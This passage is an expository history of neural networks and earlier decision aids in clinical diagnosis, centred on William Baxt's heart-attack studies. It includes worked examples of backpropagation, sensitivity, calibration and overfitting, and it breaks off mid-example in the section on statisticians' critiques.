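# Neural networks in clinical decision support since the 1990s, and the lessons of early overconfident medical AI

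## Computers in diagnosis and how a neural network works

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a probability, a warning or a suggested diagnosis. Researchers have worked on it since about 1960. In the 1990s many of them took up artificial neural networks, which are models that pass inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions and learn the weights from examples. They trained small networks to diagnose heart attacks, read cervical smears and predict survival. Some researchers, including the physician William Baxt in his work on heart attacks, reported that their networks beat doctors by wide margins. Yet few of these networks entered routine use, and people still disagree about whether the models, the studies, the institutions or the forecasts were at fault.

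### Decision aids before 1990

In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a program for acute abdominal pain. They chose the problem with care: the list of likely causes is short, doctors diagnose mostly from symptoms and examination, and surgery usually settles who was right. A clinician filled in a form, and the program gave a probability for each of seven conditions by Bayes' rule:

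P(disease, given the findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1, given the disease) × P(finding 2, given the disease) × …

For each disease, the program multiplied how common the disease is among such patients by how often people with the disease show each finding. It then scaled the results so that they added up to 1. Multiplying in this way treats the findings as unrelated to each other within a disease, which is a simplification.

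In 1971 de Dombal's team ran the program alongside doctors on 304 patients, without showing the doctors its output. The program's top choice was right in 91.8% of cases, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. Hasman's retrospective commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), attributes much of the program's success to its data. The team took the probabilities from real patients' records, and the program did significantly worse when they substituted clinicians' own estimates. They also excluded findings that doctors interpreted too inconsistently. According to Hasman, the choice of statistical method mattered less in this period than the relevance of the data.

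A later study of 16,737 patients in British hospitals found that diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% once the program was in use, and that operations that found nothing wrong fell by half. Some of that gain may have come from the form, because doctors seemed to diagnose better simply by filling it in. But the program never spread widely. The desktop version took a doctor five minutes per patient, which Hasman calls far too long for someone who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

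By then many researchers had given up on statistics and were trying to copy the reasoning of experts. The best-known result was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote at Stanford in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for severe infections. It stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule was roughly: if the organism came from the blood, is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale up to 1) that it is *Bacteroides*. When a rule depended on a missing fact, MYCIN searched for other rules that could supply it, and so built a chain from the patient's findings to a prescription.

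In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave the program ten difficult meningitis cases from old hospital charts. Eight specialists from outside Stanford rated its prescriptions and those of human prescribers, without knowing that one set came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. The design was careful, but the study covered only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best of the five by only two acceptable ratings out of 80 (52 to 50). The study also tested prescriptions only on paper, and it left open whether practising physicians would accept the program and how it would affect their patients.

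INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was more ambitious and covered all of internal medicine. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) estimated that building its profiles of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings took 15 person-years. The program ranked diseases by points. A finding that occurs in only one disease added 80 points to that disease. A disease lost 30 points if the patient lacked a finding that essentially always accompanies it, and 40 for a vital finding that it could not explain. The program settled on a disease once that disease led its competitors by 90 points or more.

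The Pittsburgh team tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which contained 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the hospital's own clinicians got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases got 35. The test favored the program, because the team had chosen from 42 cases only those whose major diagnoses were all in its database. The program's most frequent error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver disease and so did not look for a separate cause, although low potassium helps to bring on that disorder. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use and would first need a prospective trial.

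The people who built these programs were fairly modest about them in print, and the overconfidence came largely from elsewhere. Shortliffe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, recalls front-page stories in the 1980s that predicted a revolution, often centred on health care, and then the "AI winter", when the predictions failed and research money dried up. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) had already written in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to physicians.

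Part of the trouble was writing knowledge down. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN that Shortliffe edited with Bruce Buchanan, calls this step a bottleneck and describes the routine. An expert told a programmer which rules to add or change, and the programmer made the changes and reran old cases to check that they still worked. If any failed, the two discussed the problem and began again; otherwise, the expert tried new cases until a problem turned up. The team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others, but found that this was only partly true. Schwartz and colleagues explain that rules look independent but interact in ways their author must foresee, so a rule set becomes harder to extend as it grows.

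The MYCIN team thought a program might get round this by learning from large files of hospital records, though they had not tried it on MYCIN. The Leeds experience supported the idea, since counts from real patients had worked better than experts' estimates. A neural network seemed to offer a way to do this. Its weights are calculated from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, so nobody has to write a rule or estimate a probability.

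### How a network turns findings into a probability

The basic unit dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simple model of a nerve cell that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt turned this into the perceptron in 1958 and soon found a rule for learning its weights. But a single layer of weights can only separate two groups of patients with a flat boundary, and Rosenblatt's rule did not work for more than one layer. Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, describe how many researchers left the field after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed this out in 1969. Dybowski and Gant also warn against taking the biology too seriously, and regard these networks as statistical tools for recognising patterns, not as "computers that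 think".

Most medical networks of the 1990s were multilayer perceptrons. Such a network has a hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output, and it replaces the hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Large negative numbers come out near 0, large positive ones near 1, and zero gives exactly 0.5. With three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and two hidden units, the whole network consists of these formulas, the first of which applies to each hidden unit j in turn:

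hⱼ = σ(bⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + w₃ⱼx₃)

y = σ(c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

The w's and v's are weights. The constants b and c, which also count as weights, shift each sum up or down. The output y is the predicted probability.

Take an invented example. A 70-year-old arrives with chest pain, is sweating, and has a borderline change on the electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Let x₁ be 1 for the ECG change, x₂ be 1 for sweating, and x₃ be the number of decades over 50, here 2. Suppose that training has produced the weights in the following sums:

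h₁ = σ(−6 + 4×1 + 4×1 + 0×2) = σ(2) = 0.881

h₂ = σ(−2 + 1×1 + 0×1 + 1×2) = σ(1) = 0.731

y = σ(−3 + 4×0.881 + 2×0.731) = σ(1.99) = 0.88

The network gives this patient an 88% chance of a heart attack, but no single weight stands for "heart attack". The first hidden unit happens to activate only when the patient has both the ECG change and sweating, and the second's output rises with age and with the ECG change.

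The weights come from backpropagation, a method that several researchers discovered independently in the mid-1980s and that David Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. Training starts from random weights. For each patient whose outcome is on file, write t = 1 if there was a heart attack and t = 0 if there was not. The program computes y and then an error, usually the cross-entropy:

E = −[t ln y + (1 − t) ln(1 − y)]

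This is small when the network gave a high probability to what really happened. Next the program works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how E would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers E. For a weight into the output and a weight into a hidden unit the corrections are:

new v₁ = v₁ − η(y − t)h₁

new w₁₁ = w₁₁ − η(y − t)v₁h₁(1 − h₁)x₁

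Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The single-layer rule lacked the second formula, which passes the output's error back through v₁ to assign the hidden unit its share of that error. Suppose the 70-year-old turns out not to have had a heart attack, so that t = 0, and let η be 0.1. Then v₁ falls from 4 to 3.92 and w₁₁ from 4 to 3.96. After one such correction to all eleven weights, the prediction for this patient drops from 88% to 83%. The program does the same for every patient in the training set and goes through the set many times.

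Now remove the hidden layer and connect the inputs directly to the output:

y = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), which is the same as ln(y / (1 − y)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome. Dybowski and Gant note that a network without a hidden layer has the same form if it has a logistic output and is trained on the cross-entropy error. The left side of the second version is the log-odds. In logistic regression, each finding adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever else is true of the patient.

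A hidden layer lifts that restriction. These are the example network's outputs for four 70-year-olds:

| ECG change | Sweating | Probability of heart attack | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12% | −1.99 |
| No | Yes | 18% | −1.52 |
| Yes | No | 26% | −1.06 |
| Yes | Yes | 88% | 1.99 |

Sweating adds 0.47 to the log-odds of a patient whose ECG is normal and 3.05 to those of a patient with the borderline change. Statisticians call this an interaction. Plain logistic regression has only one coefficient for sweating, so it cannot produce both numbers. If it matched the first three rows, it would give the fourth patient a probability of 36% instead of 88%. Anyone who suspects the interaction can easily fix this by adding the product x₁x₂ as a term. With a coefficient of 2.58 on that term, the regression reproduces all four rows.

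A network's advantage over regression is therefore narrower than its reputation in the 1990s suggested. It can find interactions and curved relationships that nobody specified in advance, and with enough hidden units it can approximate any continuous function. This helps when the data contain strong patterns of that kind and include enough patients to estimate the extra weights reliably. Here the network has eleven weights and the plain regression has four.

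### What the measures of accuracy mean

The usual measures can be defined using an invented group of 1,000 patients with chest pain. A model gave each patient one of three probabilities of a heart attack, and the hospital later found out which patients had one.

| Predicted probability | Patients | Heart attack | No heart attack | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 588 | 2% |
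| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 | 10% |
| 60% | 150 | 63 | 87 | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Suppose the hospital flags only the 150 patients in the 60% group. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who are flagged, here 63 of 100, or 63%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who are not flagged, here 813 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 63 of 150, or 42%.

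All three measures change if the hospital moves the threshold, even though the model stays the same. If it also flags the 10% group, sensitivity rises to 88%, while specificity falls to 65% and the positive predictive value to 22%. A report that a network has higher sensitivity than doctors therefore means little without the specificity of both.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If the model is used with its first threshold in a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 are having a heart attack, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag about 13 of those 20 patients and about 95 others. The positive predictive value therefore drops from 42% to 12%. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. In the original group, the model scores 87.6% with the first threshold, while a rule that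 sends everybody home scores 90% despite missing every heart attack.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with a heart attack and one without. The model ranks the heart-attack patient higher in 65,919 pairs and gives both patients the same probability in 18,162. Counting each tie as half gives 75,000 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.83.

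A doctor who acts on the predicted probability itself needs a model that is well calibrated as well as good at ranking patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. This model is well calibrated for the first two groups but overconfident in the third, where it predicts 60% and only 42% of patients had a heart attack. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would treat all 150 patients in that group, but none of them if the model predicted 42%. The AUC does not detect this error because it depends only on the order of the patients, and changing the prediction from 60% to 42% would make the calibration perfect without changing that order.

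### How to test a finished model

Any of these figures can be misleading if it is calculated on the patients used to train the model. A flexible network can overfit, which means it fits coincidences in its training set that do not recur in new patients, such as the three patients from one street all having had heart attacks. One defence is weight decay, which adds a penalty such as λ × (the sum of the squared weights) to the error E, so that a weight grows large only if this reduces E by more than it increases the penalty. Dybowski and Gant compare it to ridge regression, an older statistical technique with the same purpose.

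The basic check is to set aside some patients' data, train the network on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-out patients. This exposes overfitting, provided that nobody adjusts the network in response to the held-out results. But the held-out patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same laboratory, referral habits and doctors filling in the records.

External validation means testing the finished model on patients from another place or time. The Leeds program shows why it matters. Hasman reports that different referral policies changed how common each disease was among arriving patients, which made the first factor in Bayes' rule inaccurate. Doctors elsewhere also interpreted some terms on the form differently, which made the other factors inaccurate and could make the program dangerous to use. Users needed training before the program worked well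 in a new hospital.

Passing external validation shows only that a model can predict. Patients may still not benefit, because doctors may ignore its predictions, already know what it predicts, or have no useful treatment for the patients it flags. To find out whether patients do better, researchers need a randomised trial, in which patients, doctors or wards are assigned at random to care with or without the software. A good trial of the Leeds program would have given both groups the structured form but only one group the computer's probabilities. Researchers could then have attributed any difference between the groups to the program's advice rather than to better record-keeping.

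## The case for neural networks: diagnosing heart attacks

The best results for neural networks in the 1990s came from patients with chest pain, and most were the work of William Baxt, an emergency physician at the University of California, San Diego. Between 1990 and 2002, Baxt tested networks on successive groups of patients. Each time, the networks detected more than 90% of the heart attacks and gave false alarms in about 4% or fewer of the other patients.

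### Why chest pain, and why a network

Chest pain is the second most common complaint in emergency departments, according to *A neural network aid for the early diagnosis of cardiac ischemia* (2002), a later paper from Baxt's group. The causes of chest pain range from trivial to deadly, and the most common deadly one is ischemia, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. If some of the muscle dies, the patient has had a myocardial infarction, or heart attack. Because a missed case can be fatal, doctors readily admit people with chest pain, and the vast majority of those they admit do not have ischemia.

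Doctors diagnosing heart attacks in the early 1990s also had to decide without the best test. Hall (1992), in *Computer beats heart doctors*, a report for *The Independent*, wrote that the enzyme test that proved a heart attack took hours, but doctors had to give clot-dissolving drugs very quickly, and these could kill a patient whose pain came from a bleeding ulcer. They had to rely on the patient's history, the examination and the ECG. Chest pain suited a computer for much the same reasons that had drawn de Dombal to abdominal pain.

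The argument for using a network was roughly that no single finding settles whether a patient is having a heart attack, so the diagnosis depends on combinations of findings. Some people with a heart attack have an unremarkable ECG, and plenty of people who sweat and feel sick are not having one. Point scores and plain regression weigh each finding separately and add up the results, and doctors tend to do the same. A network with a hidden layer can learn to give a finding a great deal of weight in one kind of patient and hardly any in another, as with sweating in the invented example of the 70-year-old.

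Baxt (1993), in *A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction*, tested part of this argument. He trained two networks with the same number of inputs, one limited to linear relationships and the other able to use nonlinear ones, and ran both on the same 350 test cases. The linear network made 21 errors and the nonlinear one made 9. Baxt also found that the effects of 8 of the 20 inputs differed markedly between patients. In a sequel, Baxt (1994) added that some of the combinations of inputs behind these differences contradicted what doctors are taught.

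The nonlinear network made less than half as many errors as the linear one, which supports the idea that combinations of findings matter. But the linear network was already right in about 94% of cases, and the best nonlinear network in 1993 was right in 97%. The doctors in Baxt's 1991 study, which had a similar number of patients, were right in about 84%. If the two groups of patients were alike, about 10 of the 13 percentage points between the doctors and the nonlinear network had nothing to do with combinations. They came from applying the same weights to every patient and basing those weights on real outcomes, as the Leeds program had done twenty years earlier. The evidence that doctors weigh findings one by one is weaker still, because Baxt's accuracy studies measured how often doctors were right, not how they reasoned.

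### The first three accuracy studies

Baxt (1990), in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, used the records of 356 emergency department patients with pain in the front of the chest, of whom 120 had had a heart attack and 236 had not. Baxt trained the network on a randomly chosen half of each group and tested it on the other half. The network correctly identified 92% of the test patients with heart attacks (about 55 of 60) and 96% of those without (about 113 of 118). Training at that time could take up to 48 hours.

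Many of those infarctions would have been obvious to anyone who could read an ECG. So Baxt also excluded every patient whose ECG showed evidence of infarction, leaving the patients for whom a doctor would most want help. The network still identified 80% of the remaining infarctions. He judged this substantially better than anything reported for physicians or other methods of analysis, but the figures he compared it with came from other papers, which involved different doctors and patients. A third of his own patients had had an infarction, whereas the share among people who turn up with chest pain is closer to a tenth.

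The next study dealt with both weaknesses. Baxt (1991), in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction*, trained a network on records of 351 patients admitted with a high likelihood of infarction. He tested it on 331 consecutive adults who arrived at the emergency department with chest pain, and compared it with the physicians caring for them. The network had a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 96.2%, versus 77.7% and 84.7% for the physicians.

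This design was much better than most in the field. Baxt took patients consecutively, so nobody could choose the easy ones. The network was also finished before the test patients arrived, so it could not have fitted chance patterns in their data. In the terms of the previous section, Baxt had validated the model on patients from a later period, but not from another place.

Baxt's third study, *Improving the Accuracy of an Artificial Neural Network* (1992), addressed the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity by using two networks, one trained on patients at low risk of infarction and the other on patients at high risk. Both analysed each new patient. If the low-risk network's output fell below a threshold, that output became the diagnosis. Otherwise, the high-risk network's output did. The low-risk network, trained on many harmless cases, was meant to rule out infarction in patients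 who were probably fine, leaving the doubtful cases to a network trained to distinguish infarctions from conditions that resemble them.

The pair of networks found 39 of 40 infarctions and correctly cleared 301 of 306 other patients. A single network with the same training information also found 39 of 40, but cleared only 287. False alarms fell from 19 to 5 with no more infarctions missed, and the probability of such a difference by chance was 0.003. Baxt set the threshold for switching between the networks empirically. If he chose it because it worked well on these 346 patients, it would look better on them than on new patients. The test groups of 1991, 1992 and 1993 are also so close in size (331, 346 and 350) that they may well share patients, and it would be unwise to count them as three separate confirmations.

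### Working through the 1991 figures

The 1991 percentages fit a group of 36 patients with infarction and 295 without. The rest follows from that:

| | Network | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Infarctions found, of 36 | 35 | 28 |
| Infarctions missed | 1 | 8 |
| False alarms, of 295 | 11 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 35 of 46 (76%) | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Negative predictive value | 284 of 285 (99.6%) | 250 of 258 (96.9%) |

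The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have the disease. It is probably the most useful number in the table for a doctor deciding whether somebody can go home. Of the patients the physicians thought were free of infarction, one in 32 had one, compared with one in 285 of those the network cleared. When the network indicated an infarction, it was correct three times out of four, while the physicians were correct less than half the time.

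These differences are large, but the sensitivity was calculated from only 36 patients with infarctions. Baxt published a 95% confidence interval of 97.2% to 97.5% for it, which is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from so few patients. If the network had missed one more infarction, its sensitivity would have fallen by 2.8 percentage points to 94.4%, far outside the interval.

An exact interval is easy to calculate. Let p be the network's true sensitivity, meaning the share it would find among a very large number of similar infarctions. The lower limit is the value of p at which finding 35 or more out of 36 would happen only 2.5% of the time:

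p³⁶ + 36p³⁵(1 − p) = 0.025, which gives p = 0.855

The upper limit is the value at which missing at least one would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p³⁶ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.999

So the data are compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 85% to over 99%. The network would miss one infarction in seven at the bottom of that range and one in a thousand at the top. The same calculation for the physicians gives a range of 61% to 90%.

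The network was probably better than the physicians at finding infarctions, even though the two ranges overlap slightly. Both judged the same patients, so the comparison depends on the infarctions on which they disagreed. The network missed one and the physicians missed eight. If the network's miss was also among the physicians' eight, they disagreed about seven infarctions and the network was right about all seven. A fair coin tossed seven times lands the same way every time with probability 1.6%. If the physicians caught the one that the network missed, they disagreed about nine and the network was right about eight. The probability of a split at least that lopsided in nine tosses is 3.9%. The study could not show how much better the network was.

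The evidence on false alarms is stronger. A difference of 34 among 295 patients is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference also matters for the argument about cost, because each false alarm could put someone in a coronary care bed they did not need.

### The larger tests

In 1991, Baxt concluded that the network might be a valuable aid to diagnosis, but that prospective testing on a larger sample of patients was needed to confirm this. He then ran that test, with more than three times as many patients.

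Baxt and Skora (1996), in *Prospective validation of artificial neural network trained to identify acute myocardial infarction*, studied 1,070 adults with chest pain at a Californian teaching hospital. Emergency physicians examined each patient and indicated whether they thought the patient had had an infarction. The network produced its own diagnosis from the data those physicians had collected. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 96.0%. The physicians' sensitivity was 73.3% and their specificity was 81.1%.

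Of the patients, 7% had an infarction, which Baxt and Skora describe as low but typical for this kind of pain. The percentages are consistent with 75 infarctions, of which the network found 72 and the physicians 55. Among the other 995 patients, the network raised 40 false alarms and the physicians 188. The positive predictive value was therefore 64% for the network and 23% for the physicians. Both values are lower than in 1991, partly because infarctions were rarer.

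This time the confidence intervals look right for the number of patients. The intervals for sensitivity, 91.2% to 100% for the network and 63.3% to 83.3% for the physicians, do not overlap. A network that had merely memorised its training patients should have done much worse in a test like this, but its accuracy and its lead over the physicians had barely changed since the smaller study. The 1996 result makes it hard to dismiss Baxt's work as a small-sample accident, and it is the best single piece of evidence that the proponents had.

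Staff in a busy emergency department do not record every item on a form, but a neural network needs a value for every input. Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002), in *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*, acknowledged that the earlier studies had not measured performance in real time, when much of the data may be unavailable. Those studies had also left out the chemical markers that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The new study used records of 2,204 patients and 40 inputs, including the first marker results, and used only what doctors knew at the initial evaluation.

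On average, 5% of the inputs were missing, and for some patients as many as 35% were. The network still identified 121 of 128 infarctions, a sensitivity of 94.5%, with a specificity of 95.9%. A table in *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a review of 23 studies, shows that the network also ranked patients better than a logistic regression did, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.870.

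The 2002 result deserves less weight than its size suggests, because the study was retrospective, took place at a single hospital, and made no comparison with doctors. The markers are another problem because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, a raised marker is part of how doctors define an infarction, so a model that receives the marker as an input is given part of the answer. They rated the 1990 and 2002 studies at high risk of bias because of how Baxt had analysed the data, and could not settle on a rating for the 1996 study.

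Baxt's group then used the same 2,204 patients for a harder question, whether a patient had cardiac ischemia of any kind. This is closer to what an emergency doctor has to decide, since a patient whose heart is short of blood needs a bed even if no muscle has died yet. To make the most of the few patients with ischemia, the group used a jackknife, repeatedly leaving out different patients, training the network on the rest, and predicting the ones left out. *A neural network aid for the early diagnosis of cardiac ischemia* reports a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 86.2%, although 41% of the marker results were missing. The network did better than a regression model and two existing diagnostic aids, but its rate of false alarms was more than three times as high as for infarction alone.

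### How widely people shared the hope

Other researchers shared Baxt's enthusiasm. The International Medical Informatics Association published its first yearbook of the best papers in the field in 1992, and its editors were surprised to find enough good work on neural networks to fill a separate section. Van Bemmel and McCray (1992), in *Advances in an Interdisciplinary Science*, counted five such papers among the 54 they had chosen. Baxt's 1991 study is listed first in *Section 6* (1992), which contains the five papers. In the same year a group from Sheffield and Edinburgh was preparing a hospital trial of its own network for diagnosing heart attacks, the subject of the headline in *The Independent*.

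The general medical journals followed, and in the autumn of 1995 the *Lancet* ran a series on neural networks for ordinary doctors. Simon Cross, Robert Harrison and Lee Kennedy wrote the introduction, Baxt covered clinical medicine, and Dybowski and Gant covered pathology and medical laboratories. Few statistical techniques get such coverage in a journal read mainly by clinicians. The journal printed letters in response from Signorini, Slattery and others (1995) and from Jefferson, Pendleton and others (1995) before the end of the year. The 1,070-patient study appeared in its first issue of January 1996. Five weeks later the *Lancet* printed replies to it, including Andreae's *Neural networks and early diagnosis of myocardial infarction* (1996).

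The other large study of the period was Swedish, *Acute Myocardial Infarction Detected in the 12-Lead ECG by Artificial Neural Networks* (Hedén, Öhlin and colleagues, 1997). It used only ECGs, with 1,120 recordings from patients with infarction and 10,452 control recordings, all from an emergency department. The data set was about ten times the size of Baxt and Skora's. For each recording, the networks received measurements from all twelve leads, taken from the part of the trace that changes most when heart muscle is injured.

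Hedén and colleagues compared the networks with a widely used ECG program that applied fixed rules, and with an experienced cardiologist. They set the networks' threshold to match the specificity of each. The networks' sensitivity was 15.5 percentage points higher than the program's at a specificity of 95.4%, and 10.5 points higher than the cardiologist's at 86.3%. The result is narrower than Baxt's because it concerns only reading ECGs, while a cardiologist on a ward also sees the patient. But it came from other researchers in another country, with far more infarctions than Baxt had, and one would expect combinations of features to matter in ECG data.

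### What the comparison with doctors tests

In the 1996 study, physicians took the history, examined the patient and recorded their findings, and the network used only those records. In one respect this makes the comparison fairer than it might seem, because the network could not outperform the doctors by having better information. The doctors had the same information and could also see how ill the patient looked. The study is therefore good evidence that software can combine an emergency doctor's findings more accurately than the doctor does, but it did not test whether software could do without the doctor.

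The doctors indicated whether they thought the patient had had an infarction. Normally they decide whether to admit, observe, treat or discharge, and they keep patients in hospital at a much lower probability of infarction than they would need to diagnose one. A doctor who thinks there is a 20% chance of infarction will say "probably not" and still keep the patient in hospital. The 20 infarctions that the physicians missed in 1996 therefore cannot be counted as 20 dangerous discharges. Some of those patients may have been sent home, but the published comparison of diagnoses does not show how many. To learn whether the network would have prevented dangerous discharges, one would have to compare its advice with the doctors' decisions about admission and discharge rather than with their diagnoses.

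Thresholds alone cannot explain the difference, because the network had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the physicians. If the physicians had been strict enough to match its 96% specificity, they would have found fewer than the 73% of infarctions they did find.

A subtler effect of thresholds does explain part of the gap. The network applied one threshold to every patient, while the physicians' figures pool the judgements of many people, some more cautious than others. Suppose that two doctors are equally good at ranking patients by risk, and that their impressions of risk follow one bell curve for patients with infarction and another for those without, two standard deviations apart. One doctor is cautious and has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 69%. The other diagnoses infarction only when fairly sure, and has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. If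 they see equal numbers of patients, their pooled sensitivity is 72% and their pooled specificity is 83%, close to what the physicians scored in 1996. Either doctor, using a steady threshold with the same 83% specificity, would have found 85% of the infarctions.

In this example, the two doctors lose 13 percentage points of sensitivity only because they use different thresholds. A computer would recover those points, which is a real benefit to patients, but any fixed rule would do the same, including a simple point score on a card. A perfectly consistent doctor of this skill would still be well short of 96% and 96%, so inconsistency cannot account for all of Baxt's result.

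The comparison was not always so one-sided. Stewart and colleagues found only four studies, up to 2020, that compared a machine-learning model with physicians in diagnosing chest pain, the latest from 1998. Two were Baxt's. In another, Chazaro and colleagues tested a network on 563 patients in 1998. The physicians found slightly more of the infarctions than the network, 87% against 85%, but had a lower specificity, 78% against 91%. Those doctors were evidently more willing to diagnose an infarction than the ones in San Diego. Whether the physicians or the network did better depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack.

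Matching the specificity first, as Hedén and colleagues did, avoids that problem, and researchers still use the method. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a deep network, one with many hidden layers, to look for heart attacks in which an artery is completely blocked. It covered 24,511 consecutive chest-pain patients at five Swedish hospitals, of whom 467 had such a blockage. At a specificity of 97.4%, the network found 62% of the blockages, compared with 27% for the standard ECG criteria that doctors use to send patients for urgent treatment. The comparison this time was with a written rule rather than a doctor. The group did not include the patients with the most obvious ECGs, because ambulances had taken them straight past the emergency department. This left the hard cases, much as Baxt had done in 1990 when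 he removed everyone whose ECG already gave the answer.

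## The statisticians' case: flawed studies and overfitted models

While Baxt was testing networks on patients with chest pain, other researchers were trying them in much of the rest of medicine. Dybowski reports in *Neural Computation in Medicine* that the number of papers on neural networks in Medline, the main index of medical journals, rose from 2 in 1990 to 473 in 1998. Some statisticians who read these papers considered the networks a flexible form of regression under a new name and thought poor methods had inflated many of the results.

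The most persistent of these critics worked at the Institute of Medical Biometry and Medical Informatics in Freiburg, Germany. In the two-part paper *Neural networks and logistic regression* (1996), Roßner, Schumacher and Vach noted that researchers had begun using networks where logistic regression would have been the standard choice, and they compared the two methods. The group then searched the literature for uses of networks in cancer and published its findings in 2000 as *On the misuses of artificial neural networks for prognostic and diagnostic classification in oncology*. In *Artificial neural networks in oncology*, a summary of the whole project, Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher concluded that there was "no evidence so far" that networks had brought real progress in diagnosing cancer or predicting its course.

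The Freiburg group argued that the published studies were too weak to show that neural networks had helped cancer patients. Most of the mistakes it found would have made the networks look better than they were. The group did not prove that networks could never help these patients.

Ahmed (2005), in *Artificial neural networks for diagnosis and survival prediction in colon cancer*, was broadly enthusiastic about networks but repeated the Freiburg group's warnings. In Ahmed's summary, the mistakes were:

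- reporting error rates that were too low, for example because the test set was tiny or because nobody gave results for patients outside the training set
- fitting risk curves that make no biological sense
- not describing the size of the network, so that readers could not judge how badly it might overfit
- comparing the network only with statistical methods much less flexible than itself
- not checking whether the difference in error rates could be due to chance
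- mishandling survival times.

### Too many weights for the patients

The number of weights in a network grows quickly. With p inputs, one hidden layer of H units and one output, each hidden unit needs p weights and a constant, and the output needs H weights and a constant:

number of weights = H(p + 1) + (H + 1)

A neural network with 20 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 units and a single output has 10 × 21 + 11 = 221 parameters, compared with 21 for a logistic regression on the same inputs.

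According to Ahmed, a typical medical network had 20 inputs and about 350 training patients. Suppose that 10% of those patients, or 35, had the disease in question:

| | Logistic regression | Network with 10 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 21 | 221 |
| Patients per weight | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| Patients with the disease per weight | 1.7 | 0.16 |

Ahmed repeats the Freiburg group's warning that overfitting generally occurs when there are fewer than two patients per weight, as is the case for this network. Ahmed also gives a stricter rule of at least three training patients per weight, under which 350 patients would support a network with only five hidden units.

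The last row of the table matters more than the one above it. A model learns to distinguish sick patients by comparing them with healthy ones, but with only 35 sick patients, adding healthy ones beyond the first few hundred helps little. Simon and Altman (1994), in *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology*, therefore advised researchers using regression to have at least ten events, such as deaths, for every variable they considered. For 20 variables, that means 200 events. Thirty-five is too few even for the logistic regression, and the network has more than six weights for every sick patient.

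A regression gives some warning of useless variables, because statistical software prints a P-value next to each coefficient, and a useless variable usually gets a high one. Networks have no such P-values. *Neural nets* (2000), from Massey University in New Zealand, links this lack to the risk of using too many weights, especially with small data sets.

Still, the number of weights is not enough to show whether a particular network has overfitted, because a network does not always use all the flexibility its weights give it. Baxt had only about 60 heart attacks to train on in 1990, few for a network of any size, yet the later networks kept their accuracy on new patients.

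### What an overfitted curve looks like

The Freiburg group ran simulations and found that careless use of networks could lead to risk curves that were "far from plausible". An invented example shows how this happens. Let x be the diameter of a tumour in centimetres and y the predicted risk of dying within five years. Suppose that training has produced this small network:

h₁ = σ(40x − 88)

h₂ = σ(40x − 104)

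y = σ(−2 + 5h₁ − 4h₂)

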